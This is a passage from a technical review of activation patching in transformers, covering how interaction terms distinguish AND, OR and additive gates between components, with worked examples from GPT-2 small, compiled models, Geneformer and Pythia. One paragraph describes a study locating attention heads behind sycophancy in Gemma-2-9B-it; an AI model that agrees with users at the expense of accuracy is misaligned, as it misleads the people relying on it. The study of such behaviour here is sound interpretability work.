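INT is small when the clean and corrupted activations are close together. The reason is that INT compares the component's effect at two settings of the rest of the model, so it depends on how fast that effect changes between them. Let Ψ be the function from the residual stream, at the point where the component writes to it, to the output measure. Let δM be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δB the change in everything else arriving at that point. The four runs place the stream at the four corners of a parallelogram with sides δM and δB. If Ψ is smooth, which it is for the usual smooth activation functions, then

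INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

where the maximum is the strongest curvature anywhere in the parallelogram. Halving both changes cuts the first two factors to a quarter of their product.

The component's own effect also shrinks roughly in proportion to δM. The interaction is therefore small compared with that effect mainly when δB is small, meaning that the rest of the model is in nearly the same state on both prompts.

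INT is exactly zero if either the component or the rest does not change. It is also zero if the effects of the two changes add up over the parallelogram, as they do wherever the downstream computation is a straight-line function. This second condition doesn't require smoothness, so it also covers the ReLU units. For example, the AND unit ReLU(x − 1) became additive when ablation set its senders to 0.5 instead of 0, because their sum never fell below 1, where the ReLU bends.

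To check the effect of distance, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues moved the patched activation of six IOI heads step by step from its clean value towards its corrupted one. INT changed about linearly with the distance, falling for name mover 9.9 and rising for S-inhibition head 8.6. The formula predicts this if the curvature stays roughly constant along the way.

### How often they disagree

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues tested how much the choice of direction matters by ranking the attention heads of three small models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B) by average NIE and again by average PIE. They ran every patch rather than approximating the effects with gradients. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

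| Task | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.989 |
| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.826 |
| Naming a later year | 0.517 |
| IOI, all names replaced | 0.509 |

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much the corrupted prompts differ from the clean ones. The two are very close in the first three rows (for subject–verb agreement, a single word changes between singular and plural) and differ more in the last two. The year task seems to fit this explanation less well, since its corrupted prompts only replace the last two digits of a year with 01.

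I think swapped names give such good agreement for another reason too. Exchanging the clean and corrupted prompts turns noising into denoising. With swapped names, it also reverses the signs of the logit difference and INT. If a dataset contains each pair equally often in both orders, the average INT will therefore be exactly zero for every head, however strong the interaction on each pair. The paper's figures are consistent with this explanation. Under the name swap, INT summed over heads averaged close to zero but varied more between prompt pairs than the summed PIE did. A researcher who used a balanced set of swapped prompts and looked only at averages would label every head additive. Replacing all the names avoids this, because the two prompts then play different roles.

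The low correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem that noising and denoising disagree, because a rank correlation gives heads that do almost nothing the same weight as the others. For IOI in GPT-2 small with all names replaced, the head ranked 59th by PIE scores +0.001 and the head ranked 123rd scores −0.008. Nearly half of the model's heads lie in that range, and their order means very little. The scores of individual heads are better evidence of the disagreement.

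The disagreement mostly disappears in the transformers used in some benchmarks, which a tool called Tracr compiles from hand-written programs. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues report that INT is very small in these models, and attribute this to the models being built from straight-line pieces. That explanation holds only where all four runs fall on the same piece, since a bend between them can produce an interaction, as in the AND unit. Still, if INT is small, a method that handles AND and OR gates badly could score well on such a benchmark, so a good score is weak evidence that the method can handle the interactions in a trained model.

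### What the IOI heads look like

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured the results in the next table for heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 prompt pairs. The corrupted prompts replace all the names with three unrelated ones, and the unit is logit difference.

| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
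| 9.6 | name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | name mover | +0.821 | +0.378 | −0.443 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | +0.254 | +0.960 | +0.706 |
| 5.5 | induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | +0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |
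| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.849 | −0.828 | +0.021 |

Head 9.9 is close to the OR pattern. Patching its clean output into the corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference more than patching any other head among the 144. Removing its clean output from the clean run (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because other heads in that run have a similar effect, and the head ranks twelfth by this measure.

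Head 8.6 is close to the AND pattern, ranking first by noising but 133rd by denoising. This is probably because its signal makes the name movers attend less to "John", and the corrupted prompt contains neither "John" nor "Mary". Restoring the signal there gives the name movers nothing useful to copy. The induction, duplicate token and previous token heads, which help produce that signal, show the same pattern.

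Dividing INT by the larger of the two effects shows how close a head is to a perfect AND or OR gate. Head 9.9 loses 89% of its effect when the rest of the model is clean, while a head in a perfect OR gate would lose all of it. About 74% of head 8.10's effect in the clean run depends on the rest of the model being clean, so the head lies between AND and additive, nearer to AND.

All these figures are averages over many prompts, which makes them precise. But for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the average PIE, so a head's pattern on one prompt may differ from the one in the table.

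### More than AND and OR

Heimersheim and Nanda attributed the gap between noising and denoising to AND and OR structures. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues argue that interaction is the more general phenomenon, and that heads with the same sign of INT can relate to the rest of the circuit in quite different ways.

Head 10.7, a negative name mover, has a positive INT, like the S-inhibition heads, but it works against the right answer. It lowers the logit difference by 1.614 when the rest of the model is corrupted and by 1.249 when the rest is clean. INT is positive because the head does less harm when the rest of the model is clean, which doesn't show that 10.7 forms an AND gate with some partner to produce the right name. INT changes sign whenever the output measure does, so its sign is only informative alongside the sign of the component's own effect.

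Head 9.6 fits no gate in the table at the start of this section. Its output helps in the corrupted run, but removing it from the clean run raises the logit difference by 0.473. AND, OR and additive gates whose senders all help cannot produce effects of opposite sign in the two directions. At an OR gate, the other senders make up for a missing one, but here the rest of the model more than makes up for the missing head. Such reversals are familiar in epidemiology. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues cite a study of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in which alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older ones.

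I find the argument convincing but incomplete. The three gates are points on a continuous scale, and several well-studied heads lie between those points or off the scale. But INT alone describes a head less well than PIE and NIE, the two numbers behind it. INT is about zero for a head that contributes 2 in both directions, a head that contributes nothing in either, and a head like 11.10 that does almost the same harm in both. Researchers who use the test to assign gate labels should therefore report both PIE and NIE.

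### The partner remains unknown

These measurements test how one component interacts with the rest of the model as a whole. An INT of +1.236 for head 8.6 shows that its effect depends on something else being clean, but not what. It could be a single head, a group of heads, an MLP layer, or the embeddings of the names. Two heads with large positive INT need not belong to the same AND gate, and two with large negative INT need not be substitutes for each other.

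Guessing a head's partners from its INT can be misleading, as the backup name mover heads show. Head 10.10 has an INT of −0.368, which suggests that it shares work with other heads, but apparently not with the three name movers, the obvious candidates. When Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ablated those three, the effect of removing 10.10 hardly changed (−0.015, with a margin of error of 0.016). Head 11.2 looks additive, with an INT of +0.002. But removing it alone raises the logit difference by 0.36, and removing it after the name movers lowers the logit difference by about 0.24. Interactions with different parts of the model can cancel in the total, so even an INT of zero doesn't rule out a gate with a particular partner. To find one, a researcher has to choose the candidates and ablate them together.

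## Ablating components together to test a suspected gate

Four runs of the model on the same prompt are enough to test a suspected gate between two components, A1 and A2. One run leaves both intact, one ablates only A1, one ablates only A2, and one ablates both. In Y11, Y10, Y01 and Y00, the first digit now stands for A1 and the second for A2, with 1 for intact and 0 for ablated. Y00 is therefore the output when only these two components are ablated and the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. In the single-component test, Y00 was the output of a fully corrupted run.

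The interaction and its ratio to the joint effect are

I = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

r = I / (Y11 − Y00)

The ratio is +1 for an AND gate, 0 for an additive gate and −1 for an OR gate. Dividing I by the joint effect makes strong and weak pairs comparable. An I of 0.2 is a small departure from additivity if the two components together contribute 4 to the logit difference, but it indicates a perfect AND gate if they contribute 0.2.

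The ratio r is useless when the joint effect is close to zero, which can happen even if the pair forms a gate. At the receiver (A1 AND A2) OR A3 from the previous section, ablating A1, A2 or both changes nothing while A3 is intact, so r is 0/0. If the researcher ablates A3 in all four runs, r becomes +1. The result of a four-run test therefore holds for one state of the rest of the model, and the researcher should report that state with the result.

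### Damage and restoration

Papers rarely print all four outputs. Most report damage, the drop from the intact model's output:

- D1 = Y11 − Y01, from ablating A1
- D2 = Y11 − Y10, from ablating A2
- D12 = Y11 − Y00, from ablating both

In these terms I = D1 + D2 − D12, and r = (D1 + D2)/D12 − 1.

Ablating either input to an OR gate alone does no damage, so joint damage above the sum of the single damages suggests an OR gate. Ablating either input to an AND gate alone does as much damage as ablating both, so the joint damage is half the sum. Joint damage below the sum therefore suggests an AND gate.

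Both readings reverse if the researcher starts with the two components ablated and measures how much restoring them brings back.

| | AND | Additive | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from A1, A2, both | 1, 1, 1 | a1, a2, a1 + a2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Joint damage against the sum | below | equal | above |
| Restoration from A1, A2, both | 0, 0, 1 | a1, a2, a1 + a2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Joint restoration against the sum | above | equal | below |

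The words "synergy" and "redundancy" are confusing here. People usually call components synergistic when their combined effect is larger than the sum of their individual effects. This describes an AND gate if the effects come from restoring the components, and an OR gate if they come from damaging them.

The rows of the table describe the same four runs from opposite starting points. An actual denoising experiment on the pair uses different runs, in which the rest of the model is also corrupted, so the measured interaction may differ. In the (A1 AND A2) OR A3 example, the AND gate is detectable only when the background is corrupted.

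### Published signs

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues use two interaction terms with opposite signs. Their INT, which compares one component with the rest of the model, is +1 for an AND gate. They define the cross-interaction xINT, for components ablated together, as the joint damage minus the sum of the single damages. For a pair, xINT = D12 − D1 − D2 = −I, so it is +1 for an OR gate. It is also the change in the damage from ablating either component when the other is already ablated.

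*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) defines the interaction between two edges as the change in the output measure when both are patched, minus the changes when each is patched alone. This equals I if the measure rises with performance, and −I if it is a loss or a KL divergence, which rises as the model gets worse.

| Quantity | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| I, and INT for a single component | +1 | −1 |
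| xINT for a pair | −1 | +1 |
| Edge interaction, performance measure | +1 | −1 |
| Edge interaction, loss | −1 | +1 |

You can check the sign convention of an unfamiliar definition by applying it to a perfect OR gate, whose damages are 0, 0 and 1. The rest of this section converts all results to I.

### When one component feeds the other

"Intact" in the four-run test only means that the researcher does not ablate the component directly. If A1 feeds A2, ablating A1 also changes what A2 computes. If A1 affects the output only through A2, ablating A1 makes no further difference once the researcher replaces A2's output, so D12 = D2 and I = D1. If the two single damages are also equal, r is +1, the same as for two separate senders to an AND gate.

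A researcher can separate the two cases by ablating A1 while holding A2 at its saved clean output. In the simple chain this does no damage, because A1 affects the output only through A2. At an AND gate it does the full damage, because the receiver still lacks one of its senders.

Another option is to patch edges instead of whole components, which also fits the definition of a gate more closely because the patch reaches only the suspected receiver. Tan and colleagues distinguish edges on the same route, where patching the later one can overwrite the effect of the earlier one, from parallel edges, where neither patch changes the message that the other edge carries. For two parallel edges into the same input of a component, they derive an approximation for small changes:

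I ≈ Δm1ᵀ Q Δm2

Here Δm1 and Δm2 are the changes in the two messages at one token position, and Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the shared input, evaluated at the input's clean value. This expression has the same form as the curvature formula for INT, with the second message in place of everything else that changes.

The approximation can miss a gate that the four runs would detect. In the clean state, the AND unit ReLU(x − 1) and the OR unit 1 − ReLU(1 − x) both have x = 2, away from the bend at x = 1. Their second derivatives are zero at x = 2, so the formula gives no interaction for either, although full ablation gives +1 for the AND unit and −1 for the OR unit. Tan and colleagues note that their result doesn't apply at the bends of a ReLU or to measures that jump, such as a choice of the top answer, but that the definition based on separate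 runs still applies in these cases.

Tan and colleagues use the derivation to justify a method for finding circuits, a graph neural network that scores each edge using information from connected edges. They tested it on 16 small benchmark transformers whose circuits are known by construction, measuring the chance that it ranks a random circuit edge above a random other edge. The median was 0.946. Without information from connected edges, it fell to 0.926. This is weak evidence that edge pairs interact in these models because, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, the connections could help for other reasons.

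The benchmark may also contain few interactions. Most of its transformers learn to imitate compiled models, the kind in which Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found very little INT. In 99 of 129 such models, INT had a magnitude below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. An operation in a compiled model reads only the variables its program gives it, so the effects of two variables add up unless some operation uses both.

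### Pairs in GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues tested pairs of early MLPs in GPT-2 small on naming a later year. Each prompt has the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and they measured the output as the mean logit of the endings above 32 minus the mean logit of the rest. They replaced an MLP's output at each position with either its mean over prompts whose first year ends in 01 or its value on the matching 01 prompt. The table gives I, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs.

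| Pair | I, mean ablation | I, matching prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | +0.286 | +0.282 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | +0.391 | +0.429 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | +0.361 | +0.394 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | −0.216 | −0.194 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | +0.039 | +0.057 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | −0.134 | −0.087 |

The researchers who first mapped this circuit described the early MLPs as a chain in which each depends on those before it, except that MLP2 does not depend on MLP1. A chain should give positive values of I, and the values are positive for MLP0 paired with each of the others. The two negative values both involve MLP2. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues conclude that MLP2 partly compensates for MLP1 and MLP3, which is correct when damage is measured from the intact state.

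The compensation is modest, however. With mean ablation, removing MLP1 alone lowers the measure by 0.374, removing MLP2 alone lowers it by 0.517, and removing both lowers it by 1.107. The single damages add up to 80% of the joint damage, and r is −0.20. "Additive with some overlap" describes this pair better than "OR gate". For all six interactions, at least the sign is the same with both replacement values.

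On IOI, the same researchers paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, whose signals the S-inhibition heads use. All 36 pairs had a positive I, from 0.004 to 0.503 in logit difference. Induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 8.6 had the largest I. Their single damages are 1.082 and 1.214, so their joint damage is 1.793 and r is +0.28.

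This is far from +1, and the calculation for chains suggests why. If 5.5 worked only through 8.6, I would equal 5.5's own damage of 1.082. It is a little under half of that, which is consistent with 5.5's signal also reaching the output through the other three S-inhibition heads, whose interactions with 5.5 are 0.240, 0.203 and 0.067. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues interpret all 36 pairs as serial dependence, which Heimersheim and Nanda call "AND" in a looser sense. The interactions don't establish that a duplicate token head and an S-inhibition head both send to the same AND gate.

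A ratio near −1 can be just as misleading. Ablating head 8.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.214, while ablating the negative name mover 10.7 raises it by 1.249. Their interaction is −0.630, so ablating both lowers the logit difference by 0.595, and r is −1.06, close to the −1 of a perfect OR gate. The pair is not an OR gate, though, because ablating just one sender to an OR gate does no damage, and these two heads have large individual effects that nearly cancel. The interaction is negative because 10.7 lowers the logit difference about half as much without the S-inhibition signal from 8.6. A gate label therefore requires both a ratio near +1, 0 or −1 and single damages that match the same gate.

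### Why averages can hide a gate

Suppose two components form an AND gate on half of the prompts and an OR gate on the other half. The average output is 1 with both intact, 0.5 with only one intact and 0 with neither. I is therefore zero, and the pair looks additive even though it isn't additive on any prompt. The mixture described earlier, in which the output depends only on A1 for half of the prompts and only on A2 for the other half, gives the same four averages.

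Calculating I for each prompt and then taking the mean still gives zero, because I is a sum of outputs and the order of the two steps doesn't matter. The researcher has to look at the distribution of the per-prompt values instead. In the mixture of AND and OR, the values form two clusters at +1 and −1. In the mixture of single dependencies, they are all zero, and the per-prompt damages show that only one component matters on each prompt.

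Averaging the ratio over prompts takes more care than averaging I, because the mean of the per-prompt ratios generally differs from the ratio of the means. On a prompt where the pair hardly matters, the joint effect may be 0.01 and the ratio 30 or −50, and a few such prompts can dominate the average. It is safer to plot I against the joint effect, or to set a minimum joint effect in advance and report how many prompts fall below it.

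In the year task, the average interaction hides large variation between prompts. For MLP1 and MLP2 under mean ablation, the 95% margin of error is 0.013 over 1,000 prompt pairs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.21. The mean interaction is −0.216, so if the values are roughly normally distributed, the interaction is positive on about 15% of prompts. For MLP1 and MLP3, the mean is +0.039 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so under the same assumption the interaction would be negative on about two-fifths of prompts.

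### Three or more components

With three components there are eight runs, one for each subset that a researcher can ablate, including the empty one. The results split into one term for every component, pair and triplet, and the terms add up to the joint damage. Mathematicians call this a Möbius expansion. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues give it in the form

xINT(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) D(R)

where the sum runs over all subsets R of the set T, |T| and |R| are the sizes of the sets, and D(R) is the damage from ablating R. For one component, the term is just its own damage. For two it is the xINT already defined, and for three it is

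xINT = D123 − D12 − D13 − D23 + D1 + D2 + D3

The table works this out for a three-way AND gate, a three-way OR gate and the mixed receiver (A1 AND A2) OR A3.

| Ablated | AND: damage | AND: term | OR: damage | OR: term | Mixed: damage | Mixed: term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1, A2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
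| A1, A3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A2, A3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each column of terms adds up to 1, the joint damage. For the AND gate, for example, the sum is 3 − 3 + 1. The three-way term is +1 for both AND and OR, so the researcher cannot tell them apart by its sign and has to look at the smaller subsets as well. For the three-way OR gate, every term for a single component or a pair is zero, so an experimenter who stopped at pairs would conclude that these three components do nothing.

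In the mixed case, the pair term for A1 and A2 is zero because A3 compensates for ablating both. To find how A1 and A2 interact when A3 is ablated, the researcher adds the three-way term to the pair term and reverses the sign. This gives −(0 − 1) = +1, the value for an AND gate.

Testing every combination of ablations for n components takes 2ⁿ runs per prompt, so three components need 8 runs and ten need 1,024. A researcher with no candidates in mind would need many runs even to search only triplets, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 487,344 of them.

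Grouping components avoids this growth. A researcher can treat each of two sets of components as a single component and apply the four-run test to the pair, but this doesn't reveal interactions within either set. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues did this with the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the other 118 heads of GPT-2 small, taking the replacement values from a prompt with three unrelated names.

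| Circuit (26 heads) | Other 118 heads | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 0 |
| intact | ablated | −1.44 |
| ablated | intact | −4.75 |
| ablated | ablated | −3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but subtract about 1.08 when it is ablated, pushing the model towards the wrong name.

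Here, ablating the second set repairs part of the damage from ablating the first, whereas at an AND gate it would have no further effect. The interaction of +2.52 and r of +0.68 might otherwise suggest something near an AND gate. The result also affects tests of completeness, because a score that divides the damage from removing the circuit by the damage from removing every head would be 1.29. A score above 1 therefore doesn't show that the circuit contains everything that matters.

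### "Redundancy" in two recent studies

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) ablated pairs of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google. They used persona prompts to induce three kinds of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Of the 96 heads they examined, 26 mattered more for agreement out of warmth than for the other two kinds.

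They call heads 22.9 and 22.3 synergistic because ablating both did substantially more damage than ablating either alone, and they infer that the heads perform complementary computations. This result rules out a perfect AND gate, where ablating both heads would do the same damage as ablating either one. It is compatible with an additive pair and with an OR gate, and only comparing the joint damage with the sum of the two individual damages could distinguish them. If the joint damage exceeds that sum, the heads are more likely to be substitutes than complements.

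Jain and colleagues call other pairs of heads redundant because ablating the second head added little damage, which they explain by the heads compensating for one another. But if the heads did that, ablating either one alone would do little damage and ablating both would do much more. An AND gate or a chain would produce the small added damage they found. A third component that covers for both heads could also explain it, but then ablating either head, or both, would do little damage.

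Jain and colleagues score ablated heads by KL divergence, which can make an additive pair look like an OR gate, as shown earlier. For small changes in the logits, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so two heads that independently push the logits equally far in the same direction give an r of −0.5. The heads' effects seem to be small here, since ablating all the highest-priority heads for this kind of sycophancy disrupted less than 5% of the layer's effect. Even a joint divergence above the sum of the individual divergences would therefore be poor evidence for an OR gate.

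The same reversal occurs on a larger scale in a study of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-activity profiles of about 100 million single cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features out of thousands. He tested eight triplets of features related to processes such as cell division and metabolism. He ran all seven combinations of ablations for each triplet on 200 cells and measured the effects on features in layer 17.

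Of 5,000 effects on later features, 94.1% were subadditive (the joint damage was less than the sum of the single damages), 5.8% were additive, and 0.14%, or seven effects, were superadditive. The joint damage averaged 0.59 of the sum for triplets from the same pathway, compared with a median of 0.74 for pairs in an earlier study. Kendiukhov concludes that the features carry redundant copies of the same information and that the model has no higher-order gates, which would need several features at once.

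When damage is measured from the intact state, the interpretation of the gates reverses. If the features were redundant copies, ablating one would do little damage and ablating all three would do far more than the sum of their individual damages, a pattern he almost never found. An AND gate gives a ratio of 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triplets, so 0.74 and 0.59 lie between additive and AND. Overlapping damage doesn't make the features substitutes for one another. Each triplet takes its features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier features may act through the later ones. Such a chain would produce subadditive damage without any AND gate.

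The fall from 0.74 to 0.59 also does not show that redundancy "deepens" with a third feature. If every pair in a triplet has a ratio of 0.74 and there is no three-way term, the expansion gives a triplet ratio of 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48. The reported 0.59 is higher, so any three-way term made the damage less subadditive than the pairs alone would predict.

A more basic doubt is whether the scale makes additive effects look less than additive. Kendiukhov measures each effect as Cohen's d, a difference in means divided by a standard deviation. If this is the standard deviation of the changes from cell to cell, it grows when several features are ablated together. Features with equal effects that vary independently between cells would then give ratios of 1/√2 = 0.71 for pairs and 1/√3 = 0.58 for triplets, even if their effects on the activations were additive. These are very close to the reported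 0.74 and 0.59. If he divided by the ordinary spread of the activations instead, the distortion would be much smaller. Recomputing the ratios from the raw changes in activation would show whether there is an interaction to explain.

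## Checking an AND or additive label against the mechanism

The four-run test shows how the effects of two components combine, but several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. A researcher can check an AND label by tracing which component reads from which, and an additive label by comparing the ablation effects with what each component writes to the output.

### Two structures behind an AND pattern

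Components A and B may both be necessary because they act in series, with B reading what A writes, or because they act in parallel and a third component, C, needs both inputs at once. The "Nobel Peace" neuron is a parallel case, since it gets "Nobel" from a head and "Peace" from the embedding. Heimersheim and Nanda describe another structure, easy to mistake for a serial chain, in which A feeds C directly while B also reads A and boosts or partly cancels A's signal.

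Path patching separates these structures because it changes only what one component receives from another. The version used by Wang and colleagues takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Do the same on the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the clean prompt with the sender's corrupted output, hold every other head at its clean output, and record what reaches the receiver.
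4. Run the clean prompt again with only the receiver's input replaced by the recorded one, and measure the logit difference.

The receiver can be a head's query, key or value, or the end of the residual stream. The table gives the expected result of noising each path alone.

| Path noised | Chain: A feeds B, B feeds C | Parallel: A and B feed C | A feeds C, and B boosts A's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
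| A → B | breaks the behaviour | no effect | weakens it |
| A → C | no effect | breaks the behaviour | weakens it |
| B → C | breaks the behaviour | breaks the behaviour | weakens it |

In the third run, Wang and colleagues let the model recompute its MLPs, so a path they call direct may pass through an MLP. A researcher who suspects that an MLP is the real receiver has to freeze the MLPs too.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) applies the procedure backwards through GPT-2 medium, finding the heads that affect the logits most and then the heads that feed those. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), a study of logical syllogisms, traces a late head, 11.10, to four earlier ones in the same way. The study noised the four paths one at a time, so the result doesn't distinguish an AND gate from an additive one.

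### The induction circuit

Induction means copying whatever followed the current token earlier in the text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". Elhage and colleagues explained this with two attention heads. A previous token head at "athan" attends to the "N" before it and writes into the residual stream that "N" came just before. An induction head at the second "N" has a query that matches the key at "athan", so it attends there and copies "athan" to the output. Ablating either head stops the copying.

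The previous token head and the induction head are in series, because the previous token head's output feeds into the induction head's key. The induction head also computes an AND of two parallel inputs. A match requires both the previous token head's output in the key and the current "N" in the query, and the "N" reaches the query without passing through the previous token head.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, measured how much of the induction heads' effect this account explains. Their model had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. They listed the paths into its two induction heads that should matter, and fed every other path into those heads from a different, randomly chosen text. They then compared the loss on each token (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) with the original model's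 loss. A score of 100% means the losses are identical, and 0% means the result is no better than feeding the induction heads entirely from the other text.

| Paths kept clean | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Value restricted to the copied token itself | 64.1% |
| Query restricted to the current token itself | 48.7% |
| Key restricted to the previous token head | 53.3% |
| All three restrictions together | 28.2% |
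| … plus nearby routes through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| … plus matching on up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| … plus repetition without a match | 73.5% |

The two-head account therefore leaves most of the effect unexplained. Some first-layer heads carry information about several recent tokens, which lets the model match longer sequences. One of the induction heads, 1.5, also favours tokens that have already appeared, whatever came before them. That behaviour doesn't depend on the previous token head, so the AND label applies only where copying depends on a match.

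The first three restrictions individually do 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% damage, which adds up to 134%, but together they do only 72%. A conjunction of query, key and value would produce joint damage below the sum, but this is weak evidence here because the score uses absolute differences in loss, where independent errors partly cancel.

The previous-token step also varies between models. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) examines three small transformers trained to recall pairs of tokens. With 4,096 pairs in the prompt, the second token of each pair placed on average 0.51, 0.59 and 1.00 of its first-layer attention on the first token.

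### How a head can need two inputs

An MLP neuron can produce a conjunction through its threshold, as the unit ReLU(x − 1) does, and an attention head can produce one by multiplication. A position's attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so if one sender writes to the query and another to the key, the match disappears when either is missing. The head then multiplies the attention weight by the value, so it copies the right token only if it attends to the right position and the value there contains the token's information.

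Even two senders that both write to the key can interact through the softmax. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so adding to a score multiplies that position's weight before the division. Suppose two senders each add 5 to the score of the same position, and all other positions score zero.

| Other positions | Attention with neither sender | With one | With both | r | Looks like |
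|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.943 | 1.000 | −0.87 | OR |
| 148 | 0.007 | 0.501 | 0.993 | 0.00 | additive |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.957 | +0.73 | AND |

One sender is enough to attract most of the attention when few positions compete for it, but both are needed when many do. The same weights can therefore produce a different gate on a longer prompt, so a label found on short IOI sentences may not hold in a long document.

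### Reading shares from the output

For additive gates there is a check that needs no ablation, because the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs. The model normalises this sum and then maps it linearly to the logits. In GPT-2 the normalisation is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies fixed gains. If c1, c2 and so on are the component outputs at the last position, the logit of token v is

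logit(v) = (c1 · u_v + c2 · u_v + …) / σ + constant

where u_v is the direction in the stream that raises the logit of v, with the subtraction and the gains folded in. Direct logit attribution treats each term, divided by σ, as that component's share. For the logit difference on IOI, the direction is u_Mary − u_John. One run gives the shares of all the components.

These shares cover only direct effects. A head that works entirely through later heads may have a share of zero and a large ablation effect. So a researcher should compare three numbers for each component: its share, the damage from ablating only its direct path to the logits, and the damage from ablating it everywhere. If the ablation replaces the component's output with a value other than zero, the researcher must first subtract that value's share from the component's. Any remaining gap between the first two numbers comes from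 the normalisation, while a gap between the last two shows that ablating the component changes the output of later components.

The shares add up to the logits by construction in every transformer of this kind, so their agreement is not evidence of an additive gate. We need to test whether each component would write the same thing if the others were missing.

### Factual recall as a sum

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) give the most detailed additive account of a behaviour. They studied how Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Their dataset had 106 prompts covering 10 relations, such as the sport a person plays or a country's capital, and they kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions.

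A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so "Summing Up the Facts" splits each head's contribution into a part from the subject ("The Colosseum") and a part from the relation ("is in the country of"). It classifies a head as a subject head if the average contribution from the subject is more than ten times that from the relation, a relation head if the reverse holds, and a mixed head otherwise.

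| Mechanism | What it favours alone | Share of the right answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | facts about the subject, such as Italy and Rome | 18% |
| Relation heads | answers of the right kind, such as Italy and Spain | 24% |
| Mixed heads | both sets, with the right answer favoured | 27% |
| MLPs at the last token | answers of the right kind | 30% |

Subject heads raise facts about the subject regardless of what the prompt asks. Head 22.17 raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan, and at least one subject head still raises it when the prompt asks for his country. The MLPs raise answers of the right kind regardless of the subject. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the tokens they raise most include the beginnings of the names Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia.

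A simplified calculation shows why adding the two contributions favors the right answer. Suppose the only candidates are Italy, Rome and Spain. The subject adds 2 to the logits of Italy and Rome, and the relation adds 2 to those of Italy and Spain. Italy then has a logit of 4 and the other two have 2, so Italy's probability is 79%. With the subject's contribution alone, Italy and Rome each have a probability of 47%.

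The same thing happens inside mixed head 22.15 on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The head adds 1.082 to "games" and 1.026 to "basketball" from the relation. It adds 0.397 to "basketball" from the subject, more than to any other token. "Basketball" has the highest total, 1.427, followed by "games" at 1.354. The partial sums also leave traces in the model's final ranking. For the Eiffel Tower, France ranks first, followed by Belgium, which fits only the relation, and Paris, which fits only the subject.

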